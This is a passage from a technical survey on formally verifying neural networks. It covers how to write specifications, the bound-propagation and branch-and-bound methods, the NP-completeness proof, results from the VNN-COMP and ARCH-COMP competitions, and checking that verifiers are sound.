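The case that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition starts from an ordinary engineering requirement. Its three networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component, such as a bearing, from 400 to 800 numbers recorded by sensors during flight. Airlines could use the estimate to repair parts only when needed. The danger is an estimate that is too long, which would leave a worn part in service.

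Ladner and colleagues reproduce the company's description of three kinds of property, each of which answers to a requirement that a maintenance engineer might state:

- A few bad readings should not change the estimate much. The matching property is local robustness, with between 2 and 16 of the inputs altered by 5 to 40 percent.
- Signs of wear should not lengthen the estimated life. This is monotonicity, which the company checks for shifts of 5 to 20 percent from a given set of readings.
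- The estimate should be plausible for the condition of the part. This is an if-then property, which requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. The company provides several, with ranges of different widths.

The engineer still has to choose numbers that are not in the requirements. Almost any change in the readings will move an estimate slightly, so "not much" needs a tolerance in hours. The size of the fault should be based on records of how sensors fail. If a loose cable typically affects 30 readings at once, a proof that covers faults in 16 readings is not enough.

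The robustness and monotonicity properties are also local. A script generates them around points picked at random from test data, so a proof that the estimate never rises near one set of readings does not apply elsewhere. If-then properties cover a whole region, but wide regions require loose limits. If parts with vibration between 2 and 3 units last from 100 to 200 hours, for example, the specification must allow any estimate in that range, even 190 hours for a part that will fail after 110.

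*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) proposes similar properties for a model built from readable rules, including that the estimate lies between zero and a declared maximum. It does not run a verifier, but it argues that the model's structure makes such proofs feasible if the designer meets certain conditions, such as keeping every rule's output within the declared range.

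### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no precise grammar, so developers wrote their own parsers, which accepted slightly different files. It also supported only a single network with one input and one output, so a specification could not directly compare two networks or two runs of the same network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, May 2026) sets out a replacement.

The new version has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each query means. A query is satisfiable if, for the given networks, some choice of inputs makes all the assertions true. Developers can use this definition to prove that a program that writes or simplifies queries preserves their meaning. Roy and colleagues checked their definitions for consistency in Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

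A query refers to a network stored in a separate file, normally in a format called ONNX. The definition therefore depends on what that file means, but ONNX has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues list what any network format must define and build the language on that list. A working group has been writing a semantics for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

Authors must now also declare the type of number a network uses. An author who chooses "real" lets the verifier calculate with exact numbers and accepts that the proof may not hold for the running program, which rounds them.

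A query in version 2.0 can contain several networks. To check monotonicity for the remaining-life estimator, the author declares the same network twice and marks the second copy as equal to the first. The query then describes a violation, in which two sets of readings differ only in that the second shows more wear, but the second gets a longer estimate. To check agreement between a network and its retrained successor, the author marks the two as isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure but may have different weights. These marks let a verifier reuse its calculations for one network on the other. Authors previously had to merge such networks into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they would run.

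Queries can also refer to a network's hidden layers, which compute its intermediate results. Some networks compress an image into a short list of numbers and then decide from that list. An engineer can state a property of the list, for instance that small changes to the image never change any number in it by more than 0.1.

Some workarounds will remain because version 2.0 of VNN-LIB still offers only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One benchmark in the competition predicts how to run a power grid, and its properties involve sines and cosines. The benchmark includes these functions in the network itself because VNN-LIB could not express them.

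In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came in versions 1.0 and 2.0. Four in the second track came only in version 2.0, including one on monotonicity and one on isomorphic networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifiers handled most of the new files but fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not recognize. An engineer who needs the new features should check that their verifier supports them.

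### When no formula defines the right answer

An engineer can define "directly ahead" exactly for an aircraft because its distance and speed are numbers, but no such definition of "pedestrian" exists in terms of pixels. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, thought it might be impossible to write a specification for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, wrote logical formulas about a classifier's accuracy, robustness and fairness, but had to treat "this image shows a panda" as a basic fact, without defining it mathematically.

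The usual substitute for a definition is a set of labelled examples. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, describe careful choice of training data as a partial specification, and warn that a model may learn something other than what its designers intended. Labelled examples also allow statistical requirements such as

P(answer is "pedestrian" | label is "pedestrian") ≥ 0.95.

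In Kawamoto's framework, checking such a formula means testing the classifier on a dataset. The result applies to other images only to the extent that the dataset represents them.

The simplest way to define a set of inputs for a verifier is to allow small changes to a labelled image, as in local robustness. A person labels a photograph as a stop sign, and the property requires the network to give the same answer for every altered version within the limit. This works with any verifier and suits a threat model in which the attacker edits files, but it covers very few of the situations a network could encounter. One benchmark in the competition has 45 properties for three networks that recognise German traffic signs, based on three photographs per network and five sizes of change. Proving all of them would therefore cover only altered versions of at most nine photographs. One of these networks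 classified 96.45 percent of German test images correctly but only 81.50 percent of Chinese ones, a drop that properties based on German photographs would not reveal.

A generative model can describe a much larger set of images with a few numbers. One of the competition's benchmarks uses a network that draws camera images of a vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the distance d to the vehicle and four further numbers, written z, that vary the rest of the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the image. If G is the generator and h the estimator, the property has the form

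|h(G(d, z)) − d| ≤ tolerance, for every d and z in small given ranges.

The verifier treats the two networks as one, so it searches over five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. The requirement is about distance, which an engineer understands. Another benchmark does the same for a controller that uses a camera to steer a taxiing aircraft. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings.

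With this method, a proof covers only the images the generator can produce, so it may leave out a wet runway at dusk. In the vehicle benchmark, the estimator is also part of the network that trained the generator. The generator could therefore produce an image that does not show the intended distance, and the estimator could still output that distance. Someone has to compare the generated images with real ones, and this test cannot prove that the generator is accurate.

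Seshia and colleagues prefer to avoid defining "pedestrian" by placing the requirement on the whole system: a car must keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. An engineer can write this as a formula about positions and check it in a simulator, where the true positions are known. The formula does not include the camera or the classifier. The classifier may mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist without violating the requirement, as long as the car keeps the minimum distance from both.

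A requirement of this kind needs a model of everything around the classifier, including the brakes, the road and other people's behaviour. Seshia and colleagues concede that nobody may be able to list everything that matters in city traffic. They suggest stating a proof's assumptions in a form that the car can check while it drives. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) also depends on assumptions. Its method can show that a simplified system never reaches a near mid-air collision, but the guarantee extends to the real system only if the aircraft move as the model assumes.

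Engineers still want to test the classifier separately, and Seshia and colleagues think they can do this with a likely specification, which a program infers from observed behaviour. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) inferred, for example, that an ACAS Xu network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 48,608 feet away and at certain angles, whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. An inferred property describes what a network does, including its mistakes, so an expert has to decide whether the network should behave that way.

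The best approach depends on the harm. The bolt manufacturer fears edited files, so it should use perturbed examples. Generated images make sense when a few numbers can describe the scene, as on a runway, and someone can test the generator. For physical harms such as collisions, a requirement on the whole system is closest to what the engineer wants to prevent, but it needs a credible model of the surroundings.

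### From metres to network inputs

Engineers state requirements in metres or feet, but most networks take inputs that developers have rescaled, often to lie between 0 and 1. The ACAS Xu query above is in feet and radians, so it would be wrong for a network that expects rescaled inputs. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting proofs about physical quantities to proofs about rescaled inputs. Their specification language, also named Vehicle, is meant to close this gap.

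Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. The wind pushes it sideways, and its strength can change by at most 1 unit per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25 metres. A small network takes the current reading x and the previous reading p, and outputs a correction c to the sideways speed. The requirement is that the car never leaves the road, and the corresponding property of the controller is that

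|2x − p + c| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |p| ≤ 3.25.

Here 2x − p is where the car would be after one more step if it kept drifting at the same rate, and c is the correction. The change in the wind can add up to 1 metre to the result, and the sensor errors can add up to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 metres, because x counts twice and p once. The car therefore stays less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres from the centre, and the edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre.

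The network does not receive x and p in metres. The developers add 4 to each reading and divide by 8, so that readings from −4 to 4 become numbers from 0 to 1. In these units, the limits of −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. If a and b are the rescaled readings, the property becomes

2.75 < c + 16a − 8b < 5.25,

which no road engineer would recognise. In Vehicle, the engineer writes the property in metres and the rescaling as a separate function. The compiler works out the converted conditions and produces two queries for a verifier called Marabou, one for each way of breaking the limit. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres.

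Mistakes in doing this by hand can be hard to notice. If someone typed −3.25 and 3.25 directly into the query, it would cover cars up to 30 metres from the centre line, and the verifier would probably return counterexamples in the fields beside the road. A query that covers too little is more dangerous. If a developer retrains the network with a new scale, on which readings from −3.25 to 3.25 become 0 to 1, but doesn't update the query, the query's input limits will cover only readings within about 2.64 metres of the centre. A proof would then leave out the edges of the road, where the controller matters most.

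Vehicle also translates the same text into a penalty for training the network and a statement for Agda. Daggitt and colleagues used Agda to prove that any controller that satisfies the property keeps the car on the road. Without such a tool, an engineer writes the property three times and checks by eye that the versions agree. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the same chain of proofs for programs in general, from the network's rescaled inputs to the behaviour of the whole program.

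The language can express only properties that Marabou can check. It rejects properties that multiply two unknown quantities and properties that combine "for every" with "there is", such as "for every position of the intruder there is a turn that avoids it". In both cases it reports which part of the specification caused the problem. Daggitt and colleagues call their car a toy example and say that the method does not easily apply to vision or language, where no property is available to specify.

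### Testing the specification

A vacuous property holds only because no input meets its conditions. Suppose an engineer swaps the two distances in the ACAS Xu query and asks for an intruder at least 1,800 and at most 1,500 feet away. No such intruder exists, so the query is unsatisfiable and every network passes. The engineer can catch this by deleting the output conditions and running the query again. If any input meets the remaining conditions, the verifier should find the query satisfiable and return a sample encounter, which an expert can check for plausibility.

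The engineer should also run the full query on a deliberately bad network, such as one that always advises "clear of conflict". If the verifier finds no counterexample, the query is wrong. This test exposes the common mistake of writing the desired output instead of the violation.

Developers may waste months trying to train a network to satisfy properties that contradict each other. Suppose the manufacturer requires local robustness at 0.03 for a photograph of a cracked bolt and for one of an intact bolt, and the two differ by at most 0.06 in every pixel. A picture halfway between them lies within 0.03 of both, so the network would have to label it both "cracked" and "intact". The manufacturer can find such conflicts by comparing every cracked photograph with every intact one. Where two are too close, it must correct a label, take a sharper picture or accept a robustness budget below 0.03.

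Checking properties in pairs can miss a contradiction. If one property allows only left or right, another only right or straight on, and a third only left or straight on, any two are compatible but all three are not. A more thorough check is to construct a function, even a lookup table, that satisfies the whole specification. If one exists, the specification contains no contradiction, although it may still be hard to train a network to satisfy it.

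A property can also hold without ruling out the harm. One ACAS Xu property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower. But the advisory is whichever option has the lowest score, so a network could give "clear of conflict" 1,400 and "strong left" 100, and order an unnecessary turn without violating the property. For the same situation, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) lists a stricter property that requires "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score.

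The head-on property has a more serious limitation. At the speeds it specifies, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. A network that advised "clear of conflict" until the aircraft were 1,800 feet apart could satisfy the property and still be useless. Like most properties that verifiers check, this one also concerns a single instant. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) distinguishes such guarantees from those about behaviour over time, which need a model of how the aircraft move.

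To check relevance, the engineer can imagine the worst network that would still pass and ask whether the harm could still happen. It could with the head-on property, and the remedy is to add properties for greater distances or a requirement on the whole flight. This check also reveals a gap in the remaining-life properties. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree* notes that one of its properties covers only the damage that the model estimates, so it does not cover a failure that the model misses.

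A network can also violate a property in a way that doesn't matter in practice. *DeepSafe* reports inputs for which a small change altered an ACAS Xu network's advice, but experts on the system said these were borderline cases of little interest. Engineers should therefore show the first counterexamples to someone who knows the application before retraining the network.

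## Proving that a trained network meets its specification

A property usually covers infinitely many inputs, so a verifier calculates with ranges of values instead of trying inputs one at a time. Simple methods are fast but often fail to prove true properties, while exact methods can take too long to be practical. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show the difference.

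### A network to verify by hand

Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = h₁ + h₂.

ReLU is the most common nonlinear step in the networks that verifiers handle. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. An engineer wants to prove that y is at most 3 and, if possible, at most 2.5.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. The sum of two numbers between −1 and 1 lies between −2 and 2, and so does their difference, so z₁ and z₂ both lie in [−2, 2]. ReLU removes the negative part, which puts h₁ and h₂ in [0, 2] and y in [0, 4]. A bound of 4 proves neither property. It is too high because interval arithmetic does not track that the two neurons share their inputs. h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ only when x₂ = −1, so y never reaches 4.

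A linear relaxation keeps that record by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. Between z = −2 and z = 2, ReLU stays at 0 up to the middle and then rises to 2. The straight line between its end points, z/2 + 1, never lies below it. Therefore

h₁ ≤ z₁/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1

y ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The terms in x₂ cancel, which could not happen with intervals. This proves that y is at most 3, but not that it is at most 2.5. The remaining error comes from the lines. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example, z₁ and z₂ are both 1, and the lines allow h₁ and h₂ to be 1.5 although ReLU(1) is 1.

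Splitting removes this error, because a ReLU is exactly linear once the verifier fixes the sign of its input. Two neurons give four cases:

- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then y = z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then y = z₁ = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
- If z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then y = z₂ = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2.
- If z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then y = 0.

So y is never more than 2, and it equals 2 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which makes the bound exact. If the engineer had asked for y to be at most 1.9, the same calculation would have produced that input as a counterexample.

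| Method | Upper bound on y | "y at most 3" | "y at most 2.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 4 | not proved | not proved |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | proved | not proved |
| Splitting on both signs | 2 | proved | proved |

### Bound propagation

CROWN, the method behind several current verifiers, extends the linear relaxation to deep networks by working backwards from the output:

1. For each hidden neuron, find a lower limit l and an upper limit u on its input z.
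2. If l ≥ 0, replace ReLU(z) with z, and if u ≤ 0, replace it with 0. Both replacements are exact. In all other cases the neuron is unstable, and ReLU(z) lies between a lower line αz, with α anywhere from 0 to 1, and the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l).
3. Take the output and substitute the upper line for every neuron with a positive coefficient and the lower line for every neuron with a negative one.
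4. Write each z in terms of the previous layer and repeat until only the inputs remain.

The result is an upper bound of the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + d. If each input can move by up to ε, the bound can exceed its value at the original input by at most ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). This is the one-line calculation that verified the bolt classifier. The limits in step 1 come from applying the same procedure to each hidden layer in turn.

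Only unstable neurons introduce errors. A larger perturbation widens the range of every z and makes more neurons unstable, so proofs become much harder.

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but some give tighter ones. For h₁ − h₂ in the small network, the substitution yields z₁/2 + 1 − αz₂. The maximum of this expression is 3 when α = 1 and 2 when α = 0, and the true maximum of h₁ − h₂ is 2. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier named α,β-CROWN that improves α by gradient steps, much as training improves the weights. Other tools pass geometric shapes through the network. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which resemble boxes with slanted sides and can therefore represent the relationship between two neurons that depend on the same input.

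### Branch and bound

Splitting on every neuron quickly becomes impossible, so most exact verifiers split only where a bound is too weak. To prove that y is at most 2.5, such a verifier first computes the relaxation's bound of 3 for the whole input box. It then splits on the sign of z₁. If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y ≤ z₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which closes this branch without a split on z₂. If z₁ ≥ 0, the bound is

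z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3,

so the verifier splits this branch on the sign of z₂ and gets 2 in both halves. It has examined three pieces instead of four, and for "y at most 3" it would not have split at all. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, closing branches early decides whether the run ever finishes.

The condition z₁ ≥ 0 also excludes part of the input box. α,β-CROWN uses this by adding a term βz₁, with β ≥ 0, to the upper bound. The term is never negative in this branch, so the bound stays valid, but adding it can lower the bound's maximum over the full box. For example, the box alone gives an upper bound of 2 on −z₁ in this branch, while β = 1 gives 0.

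A verifier can also split the input ranges. This works well for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but badly for the thousands of colour values in a photograph.

### SMT solvers and mixed-integer programming

Two older families of exact methods come from logic and from optimisation. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines logical case distinctions with arithmetic. To test whether y can exceed 2.5, Reluplex first relaxes the link between each z and its h, and searches for values that satisfy the linear constraints. It might find x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 1.5. Since ReLU(1) is 1, not 1.5, it adjusts h₁ or z₁ to make them agree and searches again. It splits on the sign of a neuron's z only when such repairs keep failing. NeuralSAT, a more recent tool, also records why a branch failed. In the small network, it could record that no counterexample has z₁ ≤ 0, and then skip every later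 case where z₁ ≤ 0.

Mixed-integer programming hands the problem to a general optimiser for linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a switch s that is either 0 or 1, with the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ us and h ≤ z − l(1 − s).

These constraints force h = z when s = 1 and h = 0 when s = 0. The optimiser usually begins by letting s take any value from 0 to 1. In the small network, the last two constraints are h ≤ 2s and h ≤ z + 2 − 2s. Adding them gives h ≤ z/2 + 1, the line from the linear relaxation, so the optimiser also begins with a bound of 3 and must fix the switches at 0 or 1 to tighten it to 2.

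The exact methods therefore search through the same sign patterns, and tools increasingly combine these methods. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming with the limits l and u that it computes by bound propagation.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method quickly finds one in every case. A fast method for any one of these problems would give fast methods for all of them.

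If someone claims that a counterexample exists with a given sign for each neuron, the claim is easy to check. Fixing the signs makes the network linear, so linear programming can confirm or reject the claim.

The proof of hardness turns a known hard problem into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. One way to encode it is as follows:

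1. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. For the clause "A or B or not C", add the neuron ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C)). It equals 1 if all three parts of the clause are false, and 0 otherwise.
3. Let the output y₁ be 1 minus the sum of these neurons. It equals 1 exactly when the values satisfy every clause.
4. To exclude inputs between 0 and 1, compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. This is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. Let the output y₂ be the sum of these terms.

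An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is then a solution of the formula. For a formula with c clauses and v variables, the network has only c + 2v hidden neurons, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

One benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, consists of 100 formulas encoded this way. Half of them have a solution. A verifier can stop searching once it finds a solution, but it must rule out every branch to prove that none exists. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA got all 100 right. PyRAT found a solution for all 50 formulas that have one, but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable within the time limit.

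NP-completeness means that no verifier can handle some networks in a practical amount of time, but it doesn't tell an engineer whether a particular network is one of them. The 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable sign patterns, yet current tools decide its properties in seconds or minutes because bounds eliminate almost all of the patterns at once. The running time is also hard to predict from the network's size, or even from the function it computes. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more unstable neurons. On a benchmark that includes such rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN left 49 of 220 properties undecided. Anyone who commissions a proof therefore has to set a time limit and plan for the answer "unknown".

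### From Reluplex to VNN-COMP 2025

In 2017, Reluplex needed between seconds and days to settle an ACAS Xu property, and some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each settled all 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47.

Researchers have held the competition every year since 2020. In 2025, eight teams submitted tools to Kaulen and his fellow organisers, but one team withdrew. Each team chose one of three types of rented computer, which all cost the same. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for running out of time. It lost 150 points for a wrong answer, since verifiers contain errors like other software. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each of the 16 main benchmarks scored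 100.

| Tool | Score (maximum 1,600) | Properties reported as true | Counterexamples | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | linear bounds, branch and bound |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | SMT-style search with bounds |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | zonotopes, branch and bound |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | zonotopes, splitting |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | star sets, some statistical methods |
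| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | star sets |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | sampling, without proof |

(Star sets are another kind of shape for representing the values that a layer can produce.)

α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 properties in these benchmarks, or 95 percent. That share says little about large networks, because 1,080 of the properties concern two tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and similar trained numbers) each. The teams also knew the benchmarks and could tune their tools to them before the organisers drew the final test sets.

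Someone who downloads a verifier and runs it unchanged should expect less. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) tested eight exact verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers from the research literature, with pixel changes of up to about 3 steps out of 255. For ReLU networks that recognise handwritten digits, at least one of the three verifiers that run on graphics processors settled 2,308 of 2,500 properties, but only 948 were settled by all three. A second tool may therefore give an answer where the first ran out of time. For CIFAR-10 networks of the same type, the three tools together settled 2,364 of 2,500 properties, but 2,262 of the answers were counterexamples, so proofs were rare mainly because the networks lacked the property, not because the verifiers failed.

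### Network size and perturbation size

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks from the 2025 competition, including some outside the main 16.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Allowed change | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | various, such as 2–16 readings by 5–40% | 39 | 23 | 0 |
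| Malware (MalBeWare) | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | not stated | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| Objects in a room (MetaRoom) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | camera moves such as 0.01 mm | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 1–15 per colour value | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | one pixel to all pixels | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 per colour value | 125 | 0 | 75 |

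A verifier can settle a high share of properties even when each covers only very small perturbations. The MetaRoom proofs cover a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A robot's camera moves much further, so the proofs show that the method works on such networks, but not that the robot will recognise a chair while driving past it. A settled property may also have been disproved. The verifier settled 43 of the 45 traffic-sign properties, all by finding ways to fool the networks.

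The malware benchmark is the closest of the seven to everyday computer security. α,β-CROWN settled all 150 of its properties, NeuralSAT 146 and PyRAT 139. Kaulen and colleagues had not yet obtained a description of the benchmark when they published, so they do not report what these properties allow an attacker to do. This gap matters more for programs than for photographs, because changing one byte of a program may stop it from working, while its author can freely add thousands of bytes that never run. If a property allows a small change to every input value, as is usual for images, it includes many files that no longer work and leaves out longer files that do. A buyer of a malware detector should therefore ask for a perturbation set based on edits that keep a program working, even though such a set is harder to encode for a verifier than a separate range for each input value.

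### Why small transformers can be harder than VGG16

VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers in the table, but α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its properties. Its size makes it hard to verify, because passing every bound through 138 million parameters takes time and memory. But the individual steps are simple weighted sums, ReLUs and maxima, which all become exactly linear after enough splits. Many neurons are also likely to stay stable when a property lets only a few pixels change.

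Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are hard to verify because their attention layers multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, and apply softmax, a function built from exponentials and a division. One split makes a ReLU linear on each piece, but no number of splits does this for a product or softmax. For example, if p and q both lie between −1 and 1, the best linear upper bounds on pq allow a value of 1 at p = q = 0, where the true product is 0. After the verifier splits the range of p in half, the largest error is still 0.5, and each further halving only halves the error again.

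The competition's transformers were tiny, with two or three layers, and they classified only about 60 percent of photographs correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of their 200 properties within 100 seconds each, PyRAT proved 83 and NeuralSAT 67. These results are not directly comparable with those for VGG16, because the benchmark's designers kept only the difficult properties, removing every photograph for which an attack succeeded or a simple bound gave a proof.

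*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026, with a similar procedure. The competition used the vision transformers again. Ladner and colleagues list results for single properties, and one tool reported at least ten of these properties as true in less than two seconds each, with no recorded answer from any other tool. These unconfirmed results may reflect a real advance in handling attention. But in 2025 some tools reported properties as true on statistical grounds, so a user should find out how the tool reached its answers before treating them as proofs.

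### Controllers that act repeatedly

A controller's output changes its own next input. A proof about a single decision therefore leaves open whether a car or an aircraft stays safe over many decisions. The usual method for this closed loop is reachability analysis:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible initial state of the vehicle.
2. Bound the controller's outputs for all states in the set.
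3. Use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach before the next decision.
4. Repeat from step 2, and check at each round that the set avoids the unsafe states.

Each round adds some states that the vehicle cannot reach, and the next round starts from the enlarged set. The sets can grow until they overlap the unsafe region even though the controller is safe.

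Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on 12 problems of this kind, without ranking them. In one problem, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons has to keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. All four tools proved that it does, in between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. In another, an aircraft descends towards an intruder about 130 feet below it and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach, a relative of α,β-CROWN, proved this for a descent of 19.5 feet per second, even if the pilot always chose the worst acceleration that the advice permits. At 22.5 feet per second and above, they found violations. (A violation is not yet a near collision, because the aircraft would still need at least 15 seconds to meet horizontally.)

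The tools have solved several problems only in reduced form. In one, a network with two hidden layers steers one spacecraft towards another and must keep its speed below a limit that depends on the distance between them. Simulations suggest that it does, but no tool has proved this for the full range of starting speeds. JuliaReach proved it only after halving that range. For a cart that balances a pole, CORA succeeded after cutting every starting range to 40 percent of its width, which leaves under 3 percent of the original set of starting states. None of the controllers in the 12 problems has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025.

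The results also depend on how each tool models the control loop. The tool immrax models a controller as reacting continuously, although the controllers in these problems make decisions at fixed intervals. Under the continuous model, a controller for a single pendulum violates the specification that the other three tools proved.

A certificate avoids computing these growing sets. It is a function V that gives every state a number. The developer proves that every state with V at or below some limit is safe, and that no single step takes the system from such a state to one above the limit. A system that starts at or below the limit then stays safe indefinitely. The proof for the road controller in *Vehicle* used the same kind of argument. In VNN-COMP 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 92 properties in two benchmarks on certificates, for systems with two to six state variables. One of these benchmarks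 uses a small network in place of a drone's equations of motion, so the proofs hold for the real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Interval-bound training computes intervals for the outputs over the whole perturbation set and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the loss that any permitted change could cause. It then lowers this bound, usually together with the ordinary loss. Crude bounds are good enough to verify the resulting network, so the verifier needs few splits or none. Set-based training does the same with more precise shapes, such as zonotopes.

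ARCH-COMP directly tests whether set-based training makes a controller easier to verify. In one problem, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, using either of two controllers of the same size, one trained ordinarily and the other with set-based training. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the other. CROWN-Reach took 135 seconds for the ordinary controller, with the starting positions divided into 640 pieces, and 22 seconds for the other, with 25 pieces. JuliaReach and immrax proved the property only for the controller with set-based training. Sasaki and colleagues do not report whether that controller performs worse in other respects, such as time or energy.

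The hand-worked network shows why accuracy can suffer. Suppose the developer wants to prove that y is at most 2.5 using interval arithmetic alone. The interval bound is 4, and the developer could simply multiply the output by 0.625 to lower it to 2.5. But the true maximum then falls from 2 to 1.25, half of what the specification allows. If the right answer for some input is 2, the network can no longer give it. Training can lower the bound in subtler ways than scaling down the whole output, but it still penalises the network for errors that appear only in the bound and not in any actual output.

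Of Melis and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 networks, the one trained for verifiability had about 20 percentage points less ordinary accuracy. This loss tends to grow with the size of the allowed change. The bolt manufacturer should settle its perturbation budget before training starts, because an unnecessarily large budget reduces accuracy on ordinary bolts.

A network that has had such training still needs verification. ARCH-COMP's double-pendulum problem has a "less robust" controller and a "more robust" one, which has a stricter specification. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the less robust controller meets its specification. The more robust one violates its specification when the pendulum starts from one corner of the permitted range.

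## Checking that a proof holds for the program that runs

A verifier can report a property as proved even though the delivered system violates it. The verifier may contain a bug, the running program may round numbers that the proof treats as exact, or the supplier may deliver a different network from the one it verified.

### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier that reports a violation supplies a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it, but a verifier that reports a proof usually supplies no evidence. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer consider bugs inevitable in tools with more than 20,000 lines of code.

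Comparing several tools exposes a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool could refute any of them. The result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built networks with properties that they knew to be false. For each network, they took these steps:

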